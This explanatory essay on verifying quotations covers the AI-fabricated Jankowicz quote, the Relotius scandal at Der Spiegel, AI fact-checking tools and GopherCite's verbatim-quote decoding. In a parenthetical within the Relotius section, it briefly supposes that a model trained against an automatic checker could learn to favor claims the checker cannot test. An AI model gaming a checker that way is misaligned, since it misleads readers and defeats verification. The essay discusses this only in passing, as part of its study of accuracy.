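Searching by date also keeps a checker from mistaking copies of a quote for confirmation of it. In July 2025 Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video of Barack Obama being arrested. India's Economic Times covered it and quoted Nina Jankowicz, an American disinformation expert, as calling it "political disinformation at its worst". The next day Jankowicz wrote on Bluesky that she had never spoken to the paper. In *Why this Indian newsroom AI story scandal should terrify readers*, Dawes (2025) thinks a language model almost certainly invented the quote.

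Dawes reports that Jankowicz then saw the quote spread from The Economic Times to MSN, and then into chatbot answers that confirmed it as real. She called this a "perfect AI Ourobouros", after the mythical snake that eats its tail. What's New in Publishing's *The Risk of AI* also reports that the quote reappeared in model responses. Neither account names the chatbots or reproduces their answers, so the evidence that chatbots repeated the quote comes mainly from Jankowicz. Such repetition can happen easily, though, because a chatbot that searches the web can retrieve an article as soon as a search engine has indexed it.

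Someone checking the quote that week might have found it in a national newspaper, on MSN and in a chatbot's answer, and mistaken one source for three. If MSN republishes the newspaper's articles, it will carry a quote whether or not the speaker said it, so its copy adds no evidence. A chatbot's answer adds none either if the chatbot has read one of those pages. Sorting the three by date leads back to one article, and the checker can ask its writer for a recording.

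The Economic Times later removed the quote without publishing a correction. A checker who opens the article now will find nothing false, and so can't trace copies of the quote elsewhere back to the original error.

Joshi (2026), in *How to breathe air when we're drowning in big tech's slop*, traced a fabricated Jeff Bezos quote through a similar loop in June 2026. A site called The Verified Post repeated the quote. The New Indian Express then published a rebuttal claiming that Bezos's remarks had been taken out of context. Joshi believes this rebuttal was AI-generated. Claude, Mistral and Ecosia's chatbot repeated the quote to Joshi. Gemini seemed to have found a page that exposed the fake, but mixed this with the false rebuttal. Debating what a quote means can make it look more genuine, because both sides assume that somebody said it.

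A chatbot may repeat a false claim even if it appears in only one place. According to OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), the two chatbots repeated false claims from a blog that a journalist had made up.

### What a failed search proves

Failing to find a quote is informative only if the search would probably have found a genuine one. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much depends on this:

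odds that the quote is genuine after the search = odds before × P(no match | genuine) / P(no match | false)

Suppose a checker is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that a quote is genuine, then finds no match. Suppose also that false quotes never produce a match. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Quote and search | Chance of missing a genuine quote | Confidence after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
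| Dylan, careful search | 5% | 17% |
| Dylan, exact phrase only | 30% | 55% |
| Mayor Reyes, unrecorded talk | 90% | 78% |

In the first row, the new odds are 4 × 0.05, or 0.2 to 1, a probability of about 17%. The same result barely changes the checker's mind about the mayor's remark, because few people write down what she says and a genuine remark would usually be missing too.

The middle row matters because people alter quotes as they repeat them. A University of Maryland search exercise started with a quote attributed to Lyndon Johnson, "The best search one can do today is the search for excellence." His original words were "The noblest search of today is the search for excellence." Searching for the full misquote would miss the original, so a checker should also try short, distinctive pieces such as "search for excellence", along with the speaker's name.

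Lehrer tried to explain the missing quotes by saying they came from unreleased footage. If Dylan had said these things only in that footage, even a perfect search of the public record would have found nothing, so Moynihan had to ask Dylan's management whether Lehrer had seen it. Three missing quotes in one chapter are more suspicious than one, but they aren't three independent pieces of evidence, because one private archive could have accounted for all of them.

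Many historical figures fall in between. In 2017 the Republican National Committee marked Abraham Lincoln's birthday with a saying about "the life in your years", and Michigan Public (2017) reported that there was no evidence he wrote or said it. Scholars have collected Lincoln's letters and speeches, so a line missing from them probably came from neither. Most of his conversation is lost, but if nobody credited him with a remark until everyone who knew him was dead, a checker should ask how the first person to do so could have known.

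To check a quote from a private person, a checker usually has to ask the speaker, and even that isn't conclusive. Kelchen, a higher-education researcher who often talks to reporters, writes that he sometimes forgets what he said by the time an article appears. When an unfamiliar publication, Town and Tourist, quoted him, he first noticed that it placed him at Seton Hall, a university he had left. A wrong affiliation is a useful clue because a checker can confirm the error without knowing anything about the conversation.

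### Testing models on famous quotes

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is an early test of whether models repeat popular errors. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and misquotations are one of its 38 categories. The best model tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, against 94% for a human with internet access. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers thought this was because bigger models are better at learning what people write, including their mistakes. Later models, whose training went beyond imitating web text, did better.

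TruthfulQA also has weaknesses. One commenter on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a critique of the dataset, counted English Wikipedia as the source for about 60% of the questions. Wikipedia is a reasonable place to look up a misconception, but it isn't a source record.

A newer study, *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 models who wrote thousands of quotes, without letting them search. GPT-5.1 named the right author for 26.7% of the quotes in one set and 22.6% in another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet did about as well, but at least six of the other models scored below 10% on both. Models did better with more famous authors. But even when the researchers matched authors of different races and sexes by the number of Google results for their names, the two leading models were about ten percentage points more accurate for white men than for any other group in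 the first set.

The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, or set it to the minimum, and included many fairly obscure authors, so the scores probably understate what a chatbot with web search can do. They also put the quote and its author into the model's input, among four similar quotes, and asked for the context in which the author wrote it. Even then, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author for 4% to 12% of quotes, depending on the group.

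The test measures whether a model agrees with an answer key, which Berman and colleagues drew from an existing corpus of 500,000 quotes. If that corpus contains popular misattributions, a model scores a point for repeating one and loses a point for naming the real author.

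## Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel: how a large checking department missed invented reporting

Nobody had fact-checked Lehrer's book, but Claas Relotius published his inventions in Der Spiegel, a German news magazine that probably had more checkers than any other magazine in the world. He began writing for it as a freelancer in 2014 and joined the staff in April 2017. About 60 of his articles appeared in the magazine or on its website, and he won about 40 journalism prizes. On 19 December 2018, Der Spiegel told its readers that he had faked interviews and sources. By then he had admitted fabricating parts of at least 14 articles, according to iMediaEthics' *Der Spiegel reporter faked interviews, quotes, sources in at least 14 articles*. When the magazine rechecked all his work, it found almost every article incorrect or completely false, according to Fehrle's *The Relotius Scandal*.

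Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019) is the fullest account of how the articles passed the magazine's checks. It is the final report of the three-member commission that investigated the case, made up of Brigitte Fehrle, a former newspaper editor, and two people who worked for the magazine. Relotius refused to talk to the commission.

### A department built to find mistakes

The checking department, called Dokumentation, had about 80 employees, around 50 of whom checked articles. Digiday's *Inside Spiegel’s 70-person fact-checking team*, written before the scandal, describes specialists in politics, science or sport, often with doctorates, who helped writers with research and later checked their manuscripts. The department's archive went back to the first issue in 1947, and software added about 60,000 articles and documents to it every week. A 2008 University of Hamburg paper reports 1,153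 corrections by the department in a single issue. When checkers had only half an hour for a web article, they concentrated on dates, names, quotations and the trustworthiness of sources.

Checking articles against an archive works well for honest mistakes. If a writer gets a minister's age wrong, the archive will have the right one. But the checkers didn't contact the people in the articles, a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal, as cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *How Der Spiegel was deceived by a fabulist* (2019). The New Yorker and The Atlantic, by contrast, rely on phone calls to those people.

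The magazine required interviewees to approve the text of question-and-answer interviews. Relotius published one with Traute Lafrenz, who was almost 100 and lived in the United States, in which she commented on the rise of a German far-right party. Klaus Brinkbäumer, then editor-in-chief, was surprised that she followed German politics so closely. He told the commission that in hindsight he should have asked for her approval.

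Relotius also wrote for the Society desk, where, unusually, a single checker had handled the long narrative articles since 2001, wherever in the world they took place. A half-time colleague later joined him. The checker rarely consulted the department's specialists, and colleagues noticed that the manuscripts he checked were strangely "white", meaning that he had corrected very little. The rules also required less checking of the descriptions of places and social settings in such articles. Probably only one checker examined the article about Fergus Falls, Minnesota, although The German Times asks how more than 60 could have missed a wrong distance in it.

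### How Relotius managed the checker

Relotius would ask the checker to recheck a minor point he wasn't sure of. He would say another point didn't need checking because he had it from the local police. This used up the checker's time and made Relotius seem scrupulous. Checkers were already short of time, because an article that reporters had spent weeks on could reach the department four hours before its deadline.

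When a detail couldn't be verified or contradicted another source, Relotius said he had seen it himself or had read the files on site. At The New Yorker, a checker would mark such a detail "on author". The checker for Der Spiegel's Society desk settled most things in conversation, so colleagues who read the manuscripts couldn't tell which details he had confirmed and which he had taken on trust.

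Relotius also wrote doubts into his articles, which looked candid but added no evidence. The Lafrenz interview mentioned gaps in her memory. The opening of "Löwenjungen" ("Lion Boys"), an article about two boys whom the Islamic State had trained as suicide bombers, seemed all too perfect to Brinkbäumer, who knew what prison interviews in countries like Iraq were like. But Relotius had raised the same doubt in the article, and that reassured Brinkbäumer.

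Relotius tried to keep his articles away from people who could contradict them. He interfered with the online publication or English translation of at least six, including those about Fergus Falls and the American football player Colin Kaepernick. He objected to printing a critical letter about the Kaepernick article, and nobody overruled him. When editors asked for recordings or notes, he said he had forgotten or mislaid them. He also prepared false evidence, as Glass did with his forged notes, by registering email addresses and Facebook accounts in the names of invented sources.

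### Plausibility and origin

A checker can ask whether a detail could be true, or how the writer came to know it. Suppose a profile says that Mayor Reyes still carries her first library card, from 1979, in her wallet. The checker can test whether this is plausible by finding out whether the town had a library in 1979 and whether Reyes was old enough to use it. The checker can test where the detail came from by finding out who saw the card and asking Reyes about it. A writer who knows the town's history can easily invent a card that passes the plausibility test.

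Checking whether a detail is plausible may add little confidence, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an editor is 90% sure a detail is true, which means odds of 9 to 1. If 95% of true details look plausible, and so do 90% of those a skilled writer invents, passing the test raises the odds to 9 × 0.95/0.90, or 9.5 to 1, which is still only about 90%. If tracing the origin confirms 90% of true details and 5% of invented ones, a confirmation raises the same starting odds to 162 to 1, or more than 99%.

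Comparing an article with published material can make a false detail seem more credible. In 2015 Relotius wrote about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman who had used a First World War shell as a vase. The basic story was true, and he had emailed her and spoken to her briefly by phone. He then apparently copied the most dramatic details from British newspapers, including the false claim that the shell was still live when she called the police. A checker who looked this up would have found the same claim in several newspapers.

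Columbia Journalism Review's *Changes at Der Spiegel, soul-searching in German media* (2019) reports that Western media had been retelling a story about boys in the Syrian city of Daraa whose graffiti supposedly started the war. The slogan and the name of the boy responsible varied between outlets. Relotius eventually claimed to have found the one boy whose graffiti started it, and he used a name that had already appeared elsewhere.

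Writers can obscure where a detail came from without inventing anything. Checkers told the commission that some colleagues dropped attributions for the sake of style, so that one person's claim was presented as fact. One article in the magazine opened with the Italian chef Massimo Bottura waking up to jazz and muttering to himself. A reader asked whether the writer had been sitting by the bed. Bottura had described his mornings to the writer, but the article didn't mention this, so readers couldn't tell whether the scene was invented.

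### Why inventions collect where nobody can check

Relotius often set his stories in war zones, prisons or remote American towns. Clemens Höges, a member of the commission, conceded that "what a man in the desert did one night" is hard to verify completely. That difficulty gives a forger a reason to set his inventions in such places.

But checking produces the same pattern even if the author has no plan. Suppose a draft contains 40 false details, 20 of which a checker can look up, and the checker catches 18 of those. Of the 22 false details that reach print, 20 could not be looked up by anyone. A language model's errors are not placed to evade the checker, but once a magazine has corrected the names, dates and famous quotes, most of the remaining errors will be in things like a remark from a private conversation.

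The errors a checker does find are a clue to the rest. When the department rechecked Relotius's articles, it found many factual errors that his checker had missed, and the commission thought that together they might have changed the magazine's opinion of his work. A more careful forger would have got those details right and saved his inventions for the others. A model doesn't do this deliberately, so its checkable quotes are a fairer sample of its reliability. They may still be a flattering one, because the quotes that are easiest to look up are often those that appeared most frequently in its training data. (A developer who trains a model against an automatic checker could teach it to favor claims the checker can't test, which would bring it closer to Relotius.)

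### The detail that editors were hoping for

The article that exposed Relotius was "Jaegers Grenze" ("Jaeger's Border"), which he wrote with another reporter about migrants heading for the United States and an armed militia waiting for them in Arizona. Before the reporting began, Matthias Geyer, who ran the Society desk, emailed the two reporters to describe the people they should find. He wanted a woman with a child from a wretched country who would cross the border with a smuggler, and a man who had naturally voted for Trump and was looking forward to the migrants' arrival. Relotius supplied a man who fit the description, adding that he had a drug-addicted daughter and tattooed hands.

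Staff told the commission that such detailed instructions were unusual, but the instructions were similar to a chatbot prompt. If a writer asks a chatbot for a quote from a teacher who worries about screens, the chatbot will produce one, and the quote will seem right partly because it is what the writer asked for.

Ullrich Fichtner, the editor who had discovered Relotius, wrote that an editor's first reaction to an article like Relotius's is "to be pleased, not suspicious". Another senior editor, Dirk Kurbjuweit, once commissioned an article from Relotius, gave him the contacts and supervised the work. The article disappointed Kurbjuweit because it lacked the storytelling of a "real Relotius". Presumably Relotius had less freedom to invent when his editor knew the sources. An editor could test a writer by choosing the contacts and seeing whether the articles become duller.

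The commission also blamed prizes and the fashion for film-like reporting. A language model produces the expected detail without these incentives. A quote that fits the story well is therefore even weaker evidence when it comes from a model than from a reporter, who sometimes hears a real quote that fits perfectly.

### Complaints that went back to the author

Outsiders noticed problems several times:

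| Date | Who noticed | What they found | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A reader of the Swiss magazine NZZ Folio | Inconsistencies in an article about a Finnish hair salon | NZZ Folio printed a correction and dropped Relotius; Der Spiegel hired him without looking into it |
| November 2015 | A reader who edited specialist magazines | Errors in the article about the shell, which he found with Google | The email went to Brinkbäumer and Geyer, but the reader never got an answer |
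| April 2017 | Michele Anderson of Fergus Falls | An article about her town that she called fiction | Der Spiegel overlooked her tweet |
| April 2017 | A Spiegel TV crew in Iraq | The "lion boys" were apparently not brothers, and one had a different name | Relotius explained the differences away |
| July 2018 | A reader who knew about the death penalty | Doubtful passages in an article about a woman who attended executions | Relotius replied to her himself and won her over |

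In her tweet, Anderson asked why Relotius had spent time in the town "if he was just going to write fiction". He had stayed for 38 days. His travel receipts would have proved that he was there, but not that he had spoken to the people he quoted, some of whom didn't exist.

The television crew had the best evidence, because they had met one of the boys. His real name was Mahmud, he was in a different prison from the one in the article, and he wanted to go home to his family. Relotius came to the editing room and talked the crew out of their doubts. He also persuaded the filmmaker to call the boy Nadim, as the article had, saying that journalists often change children's names to protect them. The name in the film therefore matched the one in the article. The crew didn't investigate further, partly because they assumed that the checkers had already verified the article.

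A complaint from a stranger is independent evidence that the magazine gets without having to look for it, but someone other than the author has to investigate it. Likewise, if a reader says that a quote supplied by a chatbot is false, the editor should check the source record rather than ask the chatbot again.

### How Juan Moreno proved it

Juan Moreno, a freelancer, reported the Mexican half of "Jaegers Grenze". On 14 November 2018 he saw the page layout with its photographs and began searching. He found that The New York Times had identified the man Relotius called Chris Jaeger as Chris Maloof. He also found an American journalist's undercover report on a militia whose members used code names such as Ghost, Spartan and Jaeger, suspiciously like those in Relotius's draft. Moreno took the report as a hint about where Relotius had found the names, whereas a checker who only wanted to know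 whether militiamen use such names would have taken it as support for the draft.

He sent his evidence to the checker in confidence that night. The next day the checker told him that his own job was only to do the normal verification, and that otherwise he had to believe the author.

On 16 November Moreno told Geyer by phone that parts of the article were fake. Geyer remembers replying that Moreno was executing either a colleague or himself. Moreno remembers Geyer accusing him of trying to destroy a talented young colleague's life. The commission printed both versions, which agree on the threat but not on the words. The call was not recorded, so some difference in wording is to be expected.

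Two days later Moreno sent Geyer a long email with names and pictures. The commission thought anyone in charge could have settled the matter then, for example by contacting Maloof through his Instagram profile or by calling the photographer. Instead, the editors gave the email to Relotius and asked for a written response, which Moreno didn't see for three weeks. On 30 November the magazine printed a cover story about climate change with passages by Relotius from Kiribati, a Pacific island nation he had never visited.

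That same day, at his own expense, Moreno drove about 700 kilometers from Las Vegas with a photographer to see Tim Foley, another of the militiamen in the article. Foley looked at a picture of Relotius and said he didn't know him. Maloof said the same a few days later, and showed the camera his hands, which didn't have the tattoos Relotius had described.

When the editors showed Relotius the videos, he produced an email from Foley's wife that he had altered so that it seemed to confirm a meeting. Her original message asked how he could publish a long article about the militia without having been there. Fichtner thought the email was strong evidence and wondered whether Moreno had paid the men in the videos. A second email supposedly came from another militiaman. Moreno had a friend open an account whose address differed from that man's by one digit and write to the newsroom, "Everything is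 true Claas is telling you. We killed three Mexicans today."

The joke showed how easily Relotius could have forged his proof. On 13 December the magazine opened his work email account and found the wife's original message. He confessed the same day, nearly four weeks after Moreno's call to Geyer.

### What the commission recommended

The commission found no sign that anyone else at the magazine had known about the fabrications. But it found that the Society desk's checker had made errors that were glaring even by the looser rules for that kind of article. The heads of the checking department themselves concluded that very careful work could have exposed Relotius if the checkers had been skeptical of his assurances. Some checkers said they didn't report sloppy writers because they didn't want to denounce colleagues.

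According to the commission, nobody had asked, "Can this be?" Asking whether a story is plausible is a good way to start. Moreno began by wondering how Relotius had got such quick access to a militia that a photographer with 20 years' experience of the area had never managed to join. But the question didn't settle anything by itself. Brinkbäumer had asked himself much the same about "Löwenjungen" and accepted the article's own account as the answer, while Moreno traced the details to the people they were about.

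Most of the commission's proposals would make origins easier to trace:

- Writers mark the source of each claim on the manuscript, and the department refuses to check articles without these notes.
- Reporters keep contact details, photographs and proof of their visits for at least two years. For interviews they provide a recording or a text that the speaker has approved.
- Each week, software picks a page at random, and the checkers examine the article on it more thoroughly, using the writer's notes and recordings and the contact details of the people in it.
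- Department heads or checkers investigate complaints, never the author, and an ombuds office takes those that get nowhere.

The random check takes little work and is probably more effective than it looks. The software picks a page rather than an article, so long articles are more likely to be picked. In an issue with 100 editorial pages, a six-page article has a 6% chance. A forger who publishes 20 such articles has about a 71% chance (1 − 0.94²⁰) of facing at least one thorough check. But Relotius had email accounts ready for his invented sources, so the check would work only if the checkers looked up the contact details themselves.

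Another proposal was for the department to leave one article a week unchecked, so that writers would work as if nobody would check their facts after them. This addresses a real problem, since some editors had come to rely on the checkers to fix poor research, but it also means knowingly printing unchecked work.

Der Spiegel gave the Society desk's articles to subject specialists as soon as the scandal broke. Fehrle wrote three years later that it had also adopted stricter rules for research and documentation, and set up an ombuds office with the head of the legal department, a checker and the head of news. She thought a case like this is "actually no longer possible" if everyone follows the rules, but added that a pessimist might just say that faking had become much more work. The pessimistic view seems closer to the truth, because a determined forger can do the extra work. A writer who carelessly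 trusts a chatbot would not do that work, so rules like these should be more effective against AI-generated quotes than against another Relotius.

DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Berlin newspaper Tagesspiegel took down opinion pieces by its former editor-in-chief, who had not disclosed using AI in them. OECD's *AI-Generated Content Causes Misinformation and Media Scandal in Germany* (2026) reports that an opinion article generated with Google's Gemini contained fabricated quotes. The media researcher Vera Katzenberger told DW that editors "cannot rely solely on what the authors say" about their use of AI.

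### Der Spiegel's own AI checker

Der Spiegel has also built AI into its checking, though the public descriptions date from late 2024 and don't show how far the magazine has taken the work since. *Meet the AI leaders* (Nicoud, 2024) reports that the checking department had made its archive searchable with ordinary questions. About 90% of the archive's articles are not on the open web, so a checker can use it to find a quote's printed source when a general chatbot would miss it. The system also writes summaries and timelines, which are no safer to quote from than Vandermeersch's summaries were.

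The second tool, which the magazine presented in the Online News Association's *Case Study* (2024), was still in beta. A checker pastes in an article, and a language model picks out the factual statements. AI agents then compare each statement with what the model learned in training and with web search results, and give it a confidence score. Human checkers look into low-scoring statements. The developers planned to add searches of the magazine's archive.

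A tool like this could help with the articles that Der Spiegel publishes unchecked because there are too many. It might well have caught the wrong distance in Fergus Falls. But checking a statement against a model's memory and a web search mostly shows whether it agrees with what others have published, and Relotius took some of his details from other publications. The Online News Association says one lesson of the project is that journalism needs AI that puts accuracy before plausibility.

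Much depends on how the tool treats details it can neither confirm nor contradict. No website would have contradicted the tattoos on Maloof's hands. If the tool scores such a detail highly because it sounds right, the invention will pass. If it flags every detail it can't trace, the checkers will get a long list from almost any honest reporter's trip and will have to call people to check them.

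## GopherCite: making a model copy its quotes from a document

Der Spiegel's tool looks for mistakes in articles that are already written. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to prevent one kind of mistake, invented quotes, while the model was still writing. Their system, GopherCite, answers questions and supports each answer with a quote from a web page. While the model writes the quote, the software lets it choose only words that continue a passage on that page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers built GopherCite from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters.

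### From a question to a quote

To answer a question such as where the ancestors of the domestic goat came from, GopherCite sends the question unchanged to Google Search and shows the model as much of one result as fits into its input, at most about 4,000 tokens. The model writes an answer with a quote. The software repeats this with the other results in turn until it has a batch of up to 64 candidates. A second model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. For the goat question, GopherCite answered that goats originated in western Asia and quoted a supporting passage from a page on goat domestication.

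Each candidate consists of a claim, a page title and a quote, in that order. Special markers open and close each part, so the software can track which part the model is writing. The model can write anything in the claim, but the title must match the title of a page in the input, and the quote must match the text of a page.

Because the claim comes first, the probability of the whole answer splits in two:

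P(claim, quote | question, pages) = P(claim | question, pages) × P(quote | claim, question, pages)

So the model produces an answer first and then finds words to support it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how a model can take an answer from its training and attach a passage that fits, so that the citation is correct even though the passage played no part in the answer. Menick and colleagues don't claim that the quoted passage shapes the answer. Whether it does matters less for a quotation than for an argument, because the reader of a quotation mainly wants to know whether the person said the words.

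### The decoding rule

Take Mayor Reyes's two sentences from the council meeting as the entire source: "We will close the library on Sundays. Nobody here wanted that." To keep things simple, count each word and each full stop as one token. If the model quotes the first sentence, its choices are as follows:

| Quote so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Any token in the source |
| We | will |
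| We will | close |
| We will close | the |
| We will close the | library |
| We will close the library | on |
| We will close the library on | Sundays |
| We will close the library on Sundays | The full stop |
| We will close the library on Sundays. | Nobody |

In every row except the first, the model may also end the quote. In a longer source, many different words could follow a common word such as "the", and the choices would narrow as the quote grew long enough to match only one passage.

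In symbols, let the source be the tokens d₁ … dₘ and the quote so far q₁ … qₖ. Once the quote has begun, the set of tokens that may come next is

A = { dⱼ₊₁ : dⱼ₋ₖ₊₁ … dⱼ = q₁ … qₖ } ∪ { end of quote }

The software finds every place where the source contains the quote so far, and collects the tokens that follow. It then sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

P′(w) = P(w) / Σ P(v), summed over all v in A, if w is in A; otherwise P′(w) = 0

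Suppose that after "We" the model gives "have" a probability of 60%, "will" 30%, the end of the quote 1% and all other tokens together 9%. Without the rule, it would probably write "We have to close the library", the altered quote from the newspaper profile. Under the rule, "have" and the other tokens drop to zero, "will" rises to about 97%, and the end of the quote gets the remaining 3%. If the page failed to load, as Shambaugh suspected in the Ars Technica case, the source is empty, so the model has no token to begin a quote with.

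The rule does not look ahead, though. If the model begins with "the" on the way to "the budget left us no choice", the only allowed continuation is "library", producing a useless fragment such as "the library on Sundays".

The developer also has to decide which text counts as the source. *RA-MTR* (2025) gives an example from a system that picks quotes to suit a passage the user is writing. The user's passage mentioned "sweet dewdrops", and the model Llama-3 put those words into a poem by George Herbert, who had written "Sweet dews". A rule that accepted any text in the input would let the model quote the user's phrase as Herbert's. GopherCite's rule accepts only quotes from the retrieved documents.

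### Teaching the model which passage to choose

A verbatim quote can still be irrelevant, so DeepMind paid people to judge whether the quotes supported the answers. Raters saw the claim, the page title and the quote. They marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers. For the training data, the researchers used only raters who agreed with the researchers' judgments at least 85% of the time. This group eventually included 113 people.

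The researchers first showed Gopher a few examples and had it generate tens of thousands of answers with quotes, so that people wouldn't have to write the training answers. They then trained it on about 5,000 that raters had found both plausible and supported. After this brief training, the model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time without the decoding rule. The rule was meant to prevent the copying errors in the other 25%.

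Next, the researchers trained a smaller model, the reward model, on about 33,000 comparisons to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer. Some comparisons included a claim with a randomly chosen sentence as its evidence, so that the reward model would learn to score such answers lower.

In the reinforcement learning stage, GopherCite wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted GopherCite's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One penalty kept the model from changing too much during this stage. Another applied to formatting faults, including quotes that didn't match the page. The decoding rule should have made mismatched quotes impossible, but the researchers explain that their software was an unfinished prototype.

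The reward model's score has one more use. If even the best candidate scores below a chosen threshold, GopherCite replies "I don't know".

### Results with and without declining

The researchers tested GopherCite on two sets of questions. Natural Questions mostly calls for short factual answers, while ELI5, named after the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", asks for explanations. The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported:

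| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher with a few examples and the decoding rule | Not reported | 20.7% |
| Trained on good examples, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Trained on good examples, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Answer and passage chosen by people | 83.5% | Not available |

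The samples were small (115 and 121 questions), and most of these figures have a margin of error of six to eight percentage points. In the first row, four out of five answers failed even though all of their quotes should have been verbatim. When software picked the sentences on the page that most resembled the answer, the success rate was 42.1%. The rule keeps the wording intact, and nearly all the improvement further down the table comes from choosing better answers and passages. Generating many candidates and keeping the best helped more than reinforcement learning.

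GopherCite also did better when it declined to answer some questions. When it attempted only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5 were plausible and supported.

If GopherCite answers 100 questions from Natural Questions, about 80 of its answers are good and 20 are bad. If it declines 30 of those questions, it gives about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, so it avoids 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones. Declining 30 of 100 ELI5 questions avoids about 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones. A magazine would probably accept either trade, because readers aren't misled when a quote is left out.

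### Supported but false

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but other raters, who compared the same answers with a list of correct ones, judged only 22.2% both truthful and informative.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it said that they burn them and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotes are real and, taken literally, support the answers.

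Menick and colleagues point out that requiring quotes encourages this. A system that has to quote a page can't easily say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, because hardly anyone has written that down. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because it found an article debunking it.

On TruthfulQA, plain Gopher, which gave no quotes, was truthful more often than GopherCite (31.0% against 22.4%). The benchmark counts "I don't know" as truthful, and GopherCite, with no threshold for declining to answer set for this test, attempted almost every question.

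Of the two checks a quote needs, the decoding rule covers the wording and leaves out the truth.

### Inserting the passage instead of generating it

Most later systems link to their sources instead of quoting them. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a research survey, lists direct quotes as one of six ways to present evidence and reports them in only one kind of task. But even systems that retrieve documents make up 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cite, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

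In a simpler design than GopherCite's, the software numbers the sentences of the council transcript, the model writes something like "insert sentence 1", and the software pastes in the stored text. The model can't change "will" to "have to" because it never writes the quote itself.

Anthropic sells a version of this, called Citations, to developers who use its Claude models. When it came out in January 2025, Willison (2025), in *Anthropic’s new Citations API*, called it interesting but noted that it took "quite a bit of assembly" to be useful. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Citations*, the developer supplies the documents and the software splits them into sentences. Claude then writes an answer containing references to those sentences in a standard format, and the software replaces each reference with the stored text and its location.

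In the documentation's example, the source reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Claude writes that the grass is green, and the software attaches the first sentence as evidence. Claude generated its own sentence, even though it looks almost the same as the one the software copied. In an older version of its documentation, Anthropic guarantees that the references are valid pointers into the documents, but this guarantee covers only the attached evidence and not what Claude writes.

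There is little public data on accuracy. Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature increased "recall accuracy" by up to 15% compared with most systems that developers had built themselves. It also quoted the head of Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, as saying that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. Neither figure measures how often quotes had been wrong before, and the announcement doesn't say how many answers the 0% is based on.

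*Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026) applies the same idea to editing. The model either writes new text or names a range of lines to keep, and software copies those lines from the original. In the tests, 74% to 98% of the correct edited text could be copied this way, depending on the material. This would have been useful to Steven Rosenbaum, who blames AI polishing for changing quotes in his book. If each quote had its own line, the model could keep that line and rewrite the text around it, but it could still change a quote in the middle of a line it rewrote.

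Given correct line numbers, Liu's software reproduced all 482 edited texts exactly. When he randomly shifted the start and end of each range by at most one line, only about 15% of the results were exact. Identifying the right lines is therefore the hard part, and a small model that Liu trained to do it got only 12% to 17% of a set of Python corrections right.

With quotes, this kind of error means that the model copies the wrong sentence exactly. An article might say that Mayor Reyes explained the new opening hours and then quote her as saying "Nobody here wanted that." An editor would probably notice that the quote doesn't fit, but an altered word is harder to spot.

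### How well models copy in 2026

In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models can copy a passage without special software. They asked models to reproduce particular passages from a document in their input, and counted an answer only if it matched the whole passage, apart from harmless differences in spacing.

| Model | Contracts | Scientific articles | Code | Random strings |
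|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three small open models, average | 13.7% | 62.3% | 76.9% | 54.5% |
| The same three with CopyGen | 23.6% | 86.4% | 82.7% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0% | 77.2% | 97.4% | 99.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model from 2026, was the best of the unmodified models on average. The test didn't include the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so these figures aren't an upper limit.

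They also aren't rates of altered quotes. DeepSeek copied long strings of random characters almost perfectly, which suggests that it rarely gets individual characters wrong. Its failures on contracts and articles probably have more to do with where the passage starts and stops, or with the format of the answer. In one example, a small model asked to copy a laboratory procedure got every word right but stopped one sentence early, leaving out what the scientists had done with the control cells.

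Zhang and colleagues' method, CopyGen, addresses both altered words and wrong endings. When the last few tokens of the answer match the source, it selects a longer stretch of the source to copy. For each token in that stretch, it compares the model's score for the source token with its score for the best alternative. The two scores are usually far apart when the model is copying correctly and close together where it makes mistakes. When they are close, a small trained add-on makes the model more likely either to keep copying or to stop. Altered words become rarer but can still occur, whereas GopherCite's rule makes them impossible.

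The researchers also tried a mask similar to GopherCite's on the three small models. The average score hardly changed (51.6% with the mask, 51.9% without), and the score on contracts fell to zero because the answers there had to put the clauses into a data format that the mask couldn't handle. A mask restricts the model to the document's text but doesn't show it where the requested passage ends. Ordinary training on the copying tasks raised the average to 91.3%, and adding CopyGen brought it to 95.2%.

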